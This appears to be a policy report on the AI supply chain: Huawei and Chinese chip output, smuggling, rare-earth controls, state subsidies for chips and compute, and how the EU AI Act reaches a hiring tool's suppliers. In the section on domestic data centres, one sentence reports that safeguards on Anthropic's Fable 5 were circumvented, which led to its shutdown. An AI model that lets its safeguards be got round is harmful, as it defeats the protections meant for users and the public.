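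Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000, counting dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. If each is equivalent to 0.8 of an H100, that output would add less than 500,000 H100-equivalents. By comparison, worldwide capacity grew by around 27 million H100-equivalents in the year to July 2026, based on Epoch AI's figures for total capacity and its growth.

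*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C was sold out by August 2026 and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200.

### Memory as the limiting layer

A rough calculation suggests that SMIC's wafer capacity does not limit Huawei's accelerator production. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies the size of Huawei's. At a yield of 40%, 32 of them work, which is enough for 16 accelerators at two dies each, so making 600,000 accelerators a year would take about 3,100 wafers a month. Analysts put SMIC's advanced capacity in the tens of thousands of wafers a month, though phone chips use much of it. At a yield of 10%, Huawei would need 12,500 wafers a month, and accelerators would compete seriously with phone chips for capacity.

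HBM is much scarcer. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes it in volume. SemiAnalysis had expected CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, which now looks optimistic. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so even two million would be enough for only 250,000 accelerators.

Huawei now ships chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of its own design but has not named the manufacturer. The memory could come from a Chinese factory, an old stockpile or smugglers. Huawei is also due to present a new HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to a draft programme cited in *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (すまほん!!, 2026).

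Huawei has told some customers to find HBM for their Ascend chips themselves, according to a report by The Information cited in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Smugglers bring it in through Hong Kong, some of it attached to decoy processors. Huawei's instruction is the best evidence that memory is the limit, because the company would be unlikely to send customers to the black market if it had enough HBM.

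China's shortages of both memory and processors stem from its reliance on foreign chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took twelve years to get from its first prototypes to mass production.

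China's cloud companies have customers and electricity but too few accelerators. They also spend less than American cloud companies. In February 2025 Alibaba announced a plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, roughly what Amazon plans to spend in one quarter of 2026.

### Smuggling, renting and subsidiaries

The largest known leak came from TSMC. In 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made, apparently for the Chinese designer Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million dies this way, enough for about 1.4 million of its 910C accelerators. BIS responded with the *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries must now presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted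 AI chip, and the November 2026 rules leave them fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

Smuggled accelerators are harder to count. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to work from court cases, sellers' advertisements and press reports. The *Financial Times* later counted at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months of 2025. If the median is about right, the number of smuggled chips was of the same order of magnitude as the lower estimates of Huawei's production.

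Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally get the same computing power by renting it. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre whose customer was a Chinese start-up. That installation alone would be about seven times the new limit. Nobody has published a reliable total for rented chips.

Chinese companies can also buy through subsidiaries. BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that the licence rules apply to a Chinese company's branches worldwide (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). A separate rule from September 2025 applied the blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, but the US government suspended it as part of a truce with China. The latest BIS notice extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

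Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how these routes can combine. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes the case, drawing on *New York Times* reporting. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after BIS blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere and four days after its own ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. With a commitment from Alibaba and borrowed money, it then bought billions of dollars of AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible source was the American affiliate of Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker. The affiliate could buy chips because the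 rules do not forbid sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting them. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and developed software to help detect smuggling, but Huang argued that no company could stop it alone.

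Nvidia sells most of its chips through server makers and other intermediaries, so it could have followed the rules without knowing where every chip ended up. McGuire thinks the case shows at least a massive compliance failure. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew. Huang didn't tell the senators how many chips went to Megaspeed, so the hearing did little to narrow the estimates.

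### China's counter-controls

China can withhold inputs too. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic components. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and these rules remain in force. In October 2025 it added five more and extended its controls to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). The October rules required case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips. China suspended the October rules after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that it has extended the suspension by two months.

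The suspension runs to 10 January 2027, as does the American suspension of its rule on subsidiaries. China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States remains suspended until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). These short extensions let both governments keep threatening to restore their controls.

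This leverage is probably easier to erode than the American kind. Akimitsu finds that mineral production is more concentrated at the refinery than in the ground. Gallium, for example, comes from aluminium ore, which many countries have. Building refineries takes years and may need subsidies, but engineers outside China know how to do it. By contrast, nobody outside ASML's network has yet built a production EUV machine.

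China has also turned down chips that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible "back doors" in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia denied that any back doors existed. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officers had orders to stop the H200. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch. Nvidia's latest sales forecast still includes nothing from China. Refusing chips during a shortage hurts Chinese developers, but it guarantees customers for Huawei and its domestic rivals.

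On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not using it through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Until China publishes a final list, exporters have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. Foreign companies that already run Chinese open-weight models could keep them, so the controls mainly threaten future releases. If China restricted those releases, Chinese developers would lose some of the foreign users they have worked to win.

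### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the export controls say they limit China's computing power. Critics say the controls push China to build a rival supply chain, and that Chinese models remain close to American ones in capability despite them.

| Claim | What it predicts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The controls limit compute | Chinese developers can't get the chips they want | Ascend 910C sold out; customers hunting for HBM |
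| The controls build up a rival | Chinese suppliers win sales and improve | Record year for Chinese memory makers; SMIC's process improving; still no HBM in volume |
| Models stay close anyway | Chinese models trail by months, not years | Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, about four months behind in early 2026 |

The evidence for the first claim is strong. Goujon and colleagues conclude that the controls keep China's total AI computing power substantially below America's, and note that the heads of leading Chinese developers repeatedly describe access to compute as a core constraint. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), McGuire used high estimates of Huawei's output and still found that its total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. McGuire favours strict controls, but the calculation from Huawei's production plan supports the same conclusion.

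It is harder to say how much of China's progress in chipmaking the controls caused. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rules, and would have subsidised SMIC and CXMT anyway. But the controls brought Chinese chip companies more customers. Chinese cloud companies preferred Nvidia while they could buy from it, and their orders now help Huawei improve its chips and software. The critics are probably right that this has sped up Chinese accelerator design.

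Chinese models' closeness to the frontier is weaker evidence about the effect of export controls than it seems, because following a frontier model takes much less compute than building it first. Many Chinese models were also trained on chips bought legally. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023, and such chips stay useful for years. A chip shortage should first limit how many users a developer can serve and how long its agents can work. The low revenues of MiniMax and Z.ai are consistent with this, though they have other causes too.

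Goujon and colleagues add that the shortage has changed China's goals. Its developers concentrate on cheap models that run on little hardware, and the government wants AI agents and devices to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027. If wide use of fairly good models turns out to matter more than having the best one, the controls will have held China back in the less important area.

The American Congress is considering tightening export controls further through the MATCH Act. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking machines, and lawmakers hope to pass it with the annual defence budget before the end of 2026 (葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026). It would stop ASML from selling any immersion machine to China (McGuire) and could also cut off spare parts and repairs for those already there (快科技, *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026). Up to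 $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government calls the bill an unacceptable extension of American law, and the EU's trade commissioner says allies should agree on controls through consultation (葉).

ASML argues that a ban would speed up China's development of its own machines (快科技). It would give China more reason to try, but its experience with EUV suggests that progress would be slow. China has had no access to EUV machines since 2019 and has still not produced chips with its own. A ban on repairs would reduce China's output sooner, because SMIC relies on machines that need regular parts and servicing. It would also give Beijing a strong reason to let its suspension of the rare-earth rules lapse on 10 January.

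## Public money for domestic chips and computing

China is subsidising every layer of the AI supply chain because American controls have cut it off from several of them. Governments that can still buy abroad are also spending heavily, mostly to depend less on foreign suppliers. Each of their programmes pays for one or two layers, and the country still relies on foreign companies for the rest.

| Programme | Public money | What it pays for | What still comes from abroad |
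|---|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS Act | $39 billion in grants, plus tax credits | Chip factories | EUV machines, TSMC's processes, most HBM |
| EU Chips Act | part of a €43 billion target | Factories, mainly for older types of chip | Accelerators, HBM, leading-edge manufacturing |
| Japan's Rapidus | about ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) planned | A 2-nanometre foundry | EUV machines, IBM's process technology |
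| EU gigafactories | up to €10 billion | Computing time in new data centres | Accelerators and their memory |
| Britain's AI Research Resource | over £1 billion planned by 2030 | Supercomputers for researchers | Accelerators and their memory |
| IndiaAI Mission | about $1.25 billion, less than half of it for computing | Part of the rent for GPUs | Accelerators and their memory |

### What industrial policy can rebuild

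Akimitsu proposes a test of where industrial policy, government support for chosen industries, can remove a chokepoint. For each mineral, the paper calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, by country at up to three stages: reserves, production and refining. If many countries have the ore but one refines most of it, the concentration comes from past investment, and other countries can build refineries too. If one country has most of the ore, subsidies for mining elsewhere achieve much less.

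| Material | Reserves | Production | Refining | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | none reported | 9,804 | not available | Recover it at existing alumina plants |
| Silicon metal | none reported | 7,590 | not available | Cheaper industrial electricity |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | New refineries |
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | New refineries |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | New refineries, with stockpiles until they open |
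| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | Cobalt-free batteries, recycling, stockpiles |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | not available | Some new mines, stockpiles |

Wherever Akimitsu has the data, the index is higher for mining than for reserves, and higher still for refining. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but does 93% of the processing. Gallium and silicon have no reported reserves because their raw materials are so common. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it.

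Private companies have not built these alternatives because a dominant producer can cut its price until a newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all gave up gallium production when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. Akimitsu therefore recommends guaranteed purchases or a minimum price. If a new gallium producer needed $150 a kilogram more than the market price, supporting a tenth of world output would cost only about $14 million a year.

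The paper analyzes policy only for minerals. It measures packaging and lithography but does not test whether subsidies could create new suppliers in either. Concentration in chipmaking also comes from past investment, but the skills it requires are much harder to reproduce than a refinery.

### Subsidised factories

The US CHIPS Act of 2022 offered grants for factories and a 25% tax credit on the investment. Congress raised the credit to 35% in July 2025, but only for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. For the largest projects, the credit is worth far more than the grants. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant is 2.5% of what it now plans to invest in Arizona, while a single plant with $20 billion of qualifying costs would earn a $7 billion credit. The Act has helped bring leading-edge production to the United States, but mostly by paying existing manufacturers to build there. In late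 2025, accelerator wafers from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

Intel won the largest grant. In August 2025 the government converted the grant's unpaid $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a military chip programme, into 9.9% of the company's shares. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no seat on the board but can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry.

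Intel's directors had little freedom to refuse the deal. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". A shareholder is suing over the deal, and a judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and secured the immediate release of the grants.

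The deal gave Intel no more money than it had already been awarded, but Intel got the money sooner and with fewer conditions. The government dropped the construction milestones attached to the unpaid grant money and gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid. It therefore gained shares in Intel but lost much of its power to make the company build.

Intel's foundry still needs outside customers. Its revenue rose 58% to $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that includes work for Intel's own product divisions (Xinhua, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*, 2026). *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the foundry's programmes for outside customers remain unfinished and that it lost $1.9 billion in the quarter. At that rate, the government's $8.9 billion would cover about 14 months of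 losses.

President Trump said in June that the government's stake in Intel was worth $60 billion and that the company was working with Apple to make chips in the United States, according to CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*. That valuation is out of date, since Intel's shares fell by as much as 30% on 30 October, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026). Large orders from Apple would be better evidence of the policy's success than the share price.

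The EU Chips Act of 2023 set a target of 20% of world chip production by 2030. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission forecast 11.7%. Intel cancelled the largest planned project, a €30 billion complex in Magdeburg, despite a German offer of almost €10 billion. TSMC is building a plant in Dresden with €5 billion of German aid, but it will make older types of chip for cars and industrial equipment.

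European data centres depend on foreign suppliers for almost all their AI hardware, according to the European Commission presentation *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026). The Commission is running a competition for European chip designers. Up to ten teams will get about €1 million each to build test boards. The best can then develop full racks, which European cloud companies and public computing centres will buy for pilot installations. Total public funding is at most about €280 million over three and a half years. Entrants must already have sent their designs to a commercial foundry, usually TSMC for a leading-edge chip.

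Japan's programme is the most ambitious of these because it would create a new leading-edge manufacturer. Rapidus, founded in 2022, made its first 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027, about two years after TSMC. The government's planned support is less than a third of TSMC's capital budget for 2026 alone. Rapidus also has no phone chips to make, so it cannot use them to improve its yields before it attempts large accelerators.

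### Europe's gigafactories

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", data centres with a combined cost of about €30 billion. Four would have at least 75,000 accelerators each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), for a total of at least 600,000 if all seven are built. The smaller sites can start with about 25,000 advanced chips each, as many as Europe's most powerful public AI centre has, and triple that number in a second phase, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

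Governments will support the EU's AI gigafactories by promising to buy computing time, not by paying for construction. These promises give a site's owners a guaranteed income to borrow against. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that national governments must at least match them.

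The EU has committed only €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. Because national governments are due to match the EU's money, €8 billion of the €10 billion in public funding is still uncertain. The timetable has already slipped. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for the smaller sites until February 2027, because some governments needed more time to settle their budgets. Bidding for the larger sites closed on 3 December. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), winners are supposed to start operating within 18 months of selection, so the first sites should open by the second half of 2028.

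The chips for Europe's AI gigafactories will still come from America, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the sites. The customers may be American too. Open Future points out that the tender lets hyperscalers reserve capacity and exempt the services they run on it from the sites' sovereignty conditions. Bidders that rely on a few such customers must show how they will bring in European ones over time, but operators with unsold capacity would have little reason to do so quickly.

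### Computing for researchers and start-ups

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on government supercomputers and credits donated by technology companies. A federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Congress has not provided funding on that scale, and the programme began as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2025 it had supported more than 400 research teams. In effect it shares out existing computing capacity, some of it owned by cloud companies.

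Britain buys its own AI computers, the largest of which in the AI Research Resource is Isambard-AI in Bristol. It cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It could repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in about three weeks if nobody else were using it. Renting the same number of chips for a year at commercial rates of $2 to $3 per chip-hour would cost $95 million to $143 million, so the machine could provide computing worth its purchase price in two to three years, not counting electricity and staff costs.

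The British government plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. World AI capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, and even if it only doubled each year, it would grow 32-fold in five years. The government could therefore meet its target while the share of world capacity in Britain's public computers shrinks.

India leaves ownership of the hardware to private cloud companies. Under the IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, the government pays up to 40% of the rent for eligible users. By early 2026 the scheme offered more than 38,000 GPUs at an average of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour, though that average includes weaker chips. The government avoids owning hardware that will become outdated, but its subsidy still pays for the same imported accelerators.

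### National data centres in the Gulf

Gulf governments are buying complete data centres equipped with American technology. Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi involving the Emirati company G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners, who planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain has ordered chips from Nvidia and AMD.

The US government decides how many chips these projects get. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Reuters had reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. On those terms, most of the chips imported into the Emirates would be under American control.

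### What the spending achieves

Public clusters are small compared with the largest private ones. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that the EU helped to fund, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and drew about 16 megawatts in the test used to rank the world's supercomputers. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1,037 megawatts of IT power, roughly 65 times as much. A recent Nvidia rack needs about two kilowatts per GPU, so all seven gigafactories together would need about 1.2 gigawatts when finished, slightly more than New Carlisle has now.

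The gigafactories' orders are also too small to give Europe much bargaining power over Nvidia. If two-thirds of the €30 billion were spent on Nvidia hardware, that would equal less than three weeks of the company's current data-centre sales. Seven separate consortia will place those orders over several years, which weakens Europe's position further.

Delay makes the problem of scale worse. A cluster that provides 1% of the world's AI capacity when it opens would provide about 0.15% two years later if world capacity kept growing at its recent rate. The chips would still be useful for many kinds of research, but a government that wanted to stay near the frontier would have to keep buying new ones.

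While chips are scarce, subsidised data centres mostly change who gets them. Subsidies for chip factories can eventually increase the supply, but this takes years. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel asked why gigafactories needed public money at all, according to Newsio's *Europe sets its sights on multi billion euro gigawatt factories* (2025).

The case for public computing is strongest for research. University groups that test safety methods, study the climate or train models for smaller languages often cannot pay commercial rates for computing, and a few thousand chips can support hundreds of such projects. Researchers can also use public machines for work that no company expects to sell.

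Domestic data centres also offer some protection against a cut-off. A Commission report quoted in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) warns that relying on foreign clouds carries "risks to service continuity". Goujon and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Fable 5 became unavailable to all users days after its launch in 2026, when someone found a way round its safeguards and this led to an export-control shutdown. A country with its own data centres could have kept running an open-weight model. But it would still need foreign suppliers for replacement chips, so this protection would last a few years at most.

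### Mutual dependence as protection

Some analysts think countries are safer if they depend on one another than if each tries to build everything. Goujon and colleagues argue that middle-sized powers will struggle to become technologically independent alone, and that allies should pool their demand and production to match China's scale. No country now has every layer of the supply chain, so cutting off a partner would hurt both sides, and duplicating every layer would waste money and scarce engineers.

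Such dependence did not stop the United States from restricting chips in 2022 or China from restricting rare earths in 2025, though it may have helped produce the truce that followed. Akimitsu cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that unequal trade dependence gives the less dependent country political power. A country that only buys chips has little it can threaten to withhold in return, even if it owns many data centres.

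By that reasoning, a smaller country gains more by strengthening a layer of the supply chain that others already need than by buying accelerators. The Dutch government did this in 2024, promising €2.5 billion for transport, housing, training and the power grid around Eindhoven after ASML had considered expanding abroad. The EU hopes to spend twice that amount from its own budget on gigafactories.

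## What rules on AI applications reach, and what they do not

Most AI laws regulate a finished product or how people use it. The EU's AI Act, the broadest of them, also regulates developers of general-purpose models, but it has few rules for companies further down the supply chain.

### One hiring tool and its suppliers

Suppose a German retailer gets 10,000 job applications a year and ranks them with software from a Spanish start-up. The start-up sends each CV to an American developer's language model, which runs in a rented data centre on Nvidia chips that TSMC made.

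The AI Act classes the recruitment tool as high-risk because Annex III, its list of sensitive uses, includes recruitment. The European Commission gives a similar example of a firm that screens CVs for apprenticeships. *Employment Spotlight*, a summary of draft Commission guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, warns employers that involving a person in the decision does not by itself change the classification.

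The start-up is the tool's "provider" and has the heaviest duties. It must manage risks, check its data for bias, document how the tool works, test its accuracy and security, and design it so that a person can oversee it. For a hiring tool, the provider may assess its own compliance instead of paying an outside body. It must then register the tool in an EU database and report serious incidents. The Act's amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers wherever they are based, so an American start-up selling to the retailer would have the same duties.

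The retailer is the "deployer", and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out its duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person with real authority in charge of oversight, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants it is using the tool, and stop using it if it has reason to think the tool is dangerous.

| Company | Main duties under the AI Act | Start date |
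|---|---|---|
| Retailer (deployer) | Oversight, logs, informing applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Start-up (provider) | Risk management, testing, documentation, registration | 2 December 2027 |
| Model developer | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; safety duties for the largest models | 2 August 2025 |
| Cloud company | None by name; possibly a written agreement with the start-up | 2 December 2027 |
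| Nvidia, TSMC, ASML, power company | None for supplying these inputs | not applicable |

The cloud company's position is uncertain. Under *Article 25* (European Commission), a third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and help the provider needs. The explanatory text in *Recital 88* (Mishcon de Reya) mentions services for training, testing and integrating models, which could describe some of what a cloud company sells. Even then, the cloud company would owe the start-up only information, technical access and help with compliance. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the companies along the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, with no category for a company that only supplies hardware.

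### What applies after the 2026 amendments

The duties for hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

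Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments delayed the requirements without fixing this. The amendments also give the start-up a reason to launch its hiring tool in November 2027. A tool already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, as are further copies of the same model. A private employer could use the November version indefinitely, while tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

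The amendments also now allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a model developer that fails to make the written agreement with the start-up it supplies. Releasing the model under an open-source licence would not exempt the developer.

If the retailer instead turns an ordinary chatbot into a CV screener, the retailer becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must help the retailer comply, unless the maker has clearly said that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. One sentence in the chatbot's terms could therefore remove the maker's obligation to help, and the retailer would still have to comply.

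Some rules already apply to hiring, including data-protection and discrimination laws that long predate the EU's AI Act. The Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work since February 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models.

### What compliance cannot change

The start-up can meet every requirement and still have no control over its suppliers' prices, capacity or terms.

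Price matters least for a simple screening tool. If each application takes 5,000 tokens at an illustrative $10 per million, the model costs 5 cents per applicant and $500 a year for the retailer. Doubling the price would hardly affect the start-up. An AI agent that interviews applicants and uses a million tokens on each would cost $100,000 a year, so the same increase would hurt the start-up badly.

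Availability is a greater risk. A model developer short of chips can limit the start-up's use, serve larger customers first or retire the model. Retiring it would force the start-up to move to a newer model, test the tool again and perhaps rewrite parts of it. If the replacement counted as a significant design change, a tool exempt from the high-risk rules would lose its exemption because of the model developer's decision.

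A supplier's terms can be stricter than the law and take effect sooner. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 bars customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. A hiring tool built on OpenAI's models therefore had to keep a person involved more than two years before the AI Act's oversight rules start. OpenAI can change this requirement without legislative approval.

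The AI Act entitles the start-up to documentation about the model and lets it complain to the EU's AI Office if the developer breaks the Act. The Act gives it no right to a fair price or continued service. Competition law might help if a dominant supplier abused its position, though cases take years.

### How responsibility gets lost

The retailer's tool might rank applicants with certain names lower than equally qualified ones. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three language models by putting different names on the same CVs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons. This kind of bias starts in the model. The start-up can test for it and hide applicants' names, but usually can't retrain the model, and the retailer may never see the comparison that would reveal it.

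In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) explain why it is hard to hold anyone responsible for such problems. Several companies contribute to each result, and no single one controls it. Each knows its direct suppliers and customers but can see little beyond them, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". Because companies sell AI as a continuing service, a supplier can change the system after the customer has tested it. The companies may also be in different countries with different laws.

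For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers about guidelines that ask developers to consider how their systems could cause harm. Many of the engineers thought these questions were beyond their power or not their job. Those who built general components left it to the developers using them to consider harm, while those developers assumed the builders had already checked. Dividing software into modules made this attitude seem reasonable, because modules are designed so that their builders need not know every use.

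The interviews are few and predate the AI Act, which addresses part of the criticism by making a provider responsible and requiring a written agreement with its suppliers. The agreement helps the start-up understand its direct suppliers, but the start-up can learn little from it about the companies that labelled the model's training data or who else has a claim on the data centre.

Supervision is also split between a national authority, which supervises the start-up's tool, and the AI Office, which supervises the model it is built on. If the model developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both. A regulator can therefore investigate an integrated company more easily than a chain of separate ones.

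### Mapping the dependencies

A public map of who supplies whom would help regulators see past the accountability horizon. Cen and colleagues published such a map, which also shows circular financing, in November 2026. They searched Google for news of deals and partnerships involving 36 model developers, month by month from November 2022. A language model then read each document twice and recorded which organisations it connected, how, and in which direction. After cleaning, the map had about 37,500 links between 4,520 organisations.

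Google had the most connections, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The best-connected tenth of companies accounted for 80% of the links between companies. A separate calculation used supply relationships to rank organisations by how far upstream they were. TSMC came first, and government bodies and corporate customers such as Uber were near the bottom.

Hardware and computing was the most concentrated part of the map. Its Herfindahl-Hirschman index was 540 on the usual scale, as if about 18 of the 740 companies shared all the links equally. This is far below Akimitsu's figures of 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 8,100 for advanced packaging, largely because it measures shares of reported relationships rather than sales. Neither TSMC nor ASML is among the fifteen best-connected organisations for the same reason, since a monopolist with few customers has few links even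 if it can delay the whole industry.

The map is fairly accurate about what it includes. Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries by hand and confirmed 45. One had the wrong status, and they could no longer check the other four. The map's coverage is uneven, however. The searches were run in English from San Francisco and found the most about companies close to the 36 developers. Press coverage can also mislead. The map has 31 documents about Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and their figures range from about $20 billion to $100 billion.

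A regulator could use the map to find out which companies depend on a large model developer. It would probably not find the Spanish start-up, because contracts between small companies rarely make the news. The regulator would need a law requiring companies to disclose their suppliers to find it.

### When a supplier makes the rules

Infrastructure companies sometimes act where no regulator does. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

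Microsoft did this in seven weeks, without a court order or a new law. A rule on AI applications probably wouldn't have worked as fast, or bound a foreign intelligence service at all. But the company acted only after journalists had investigated. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that Israel's military had broken Microsoft's terms. Smith said that Microsoft had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and emails. A cloud company that respects its customers' privacy can't easily see how they use its services.

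The effect was also limited. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had quickly moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to provide other services to Israel's military.

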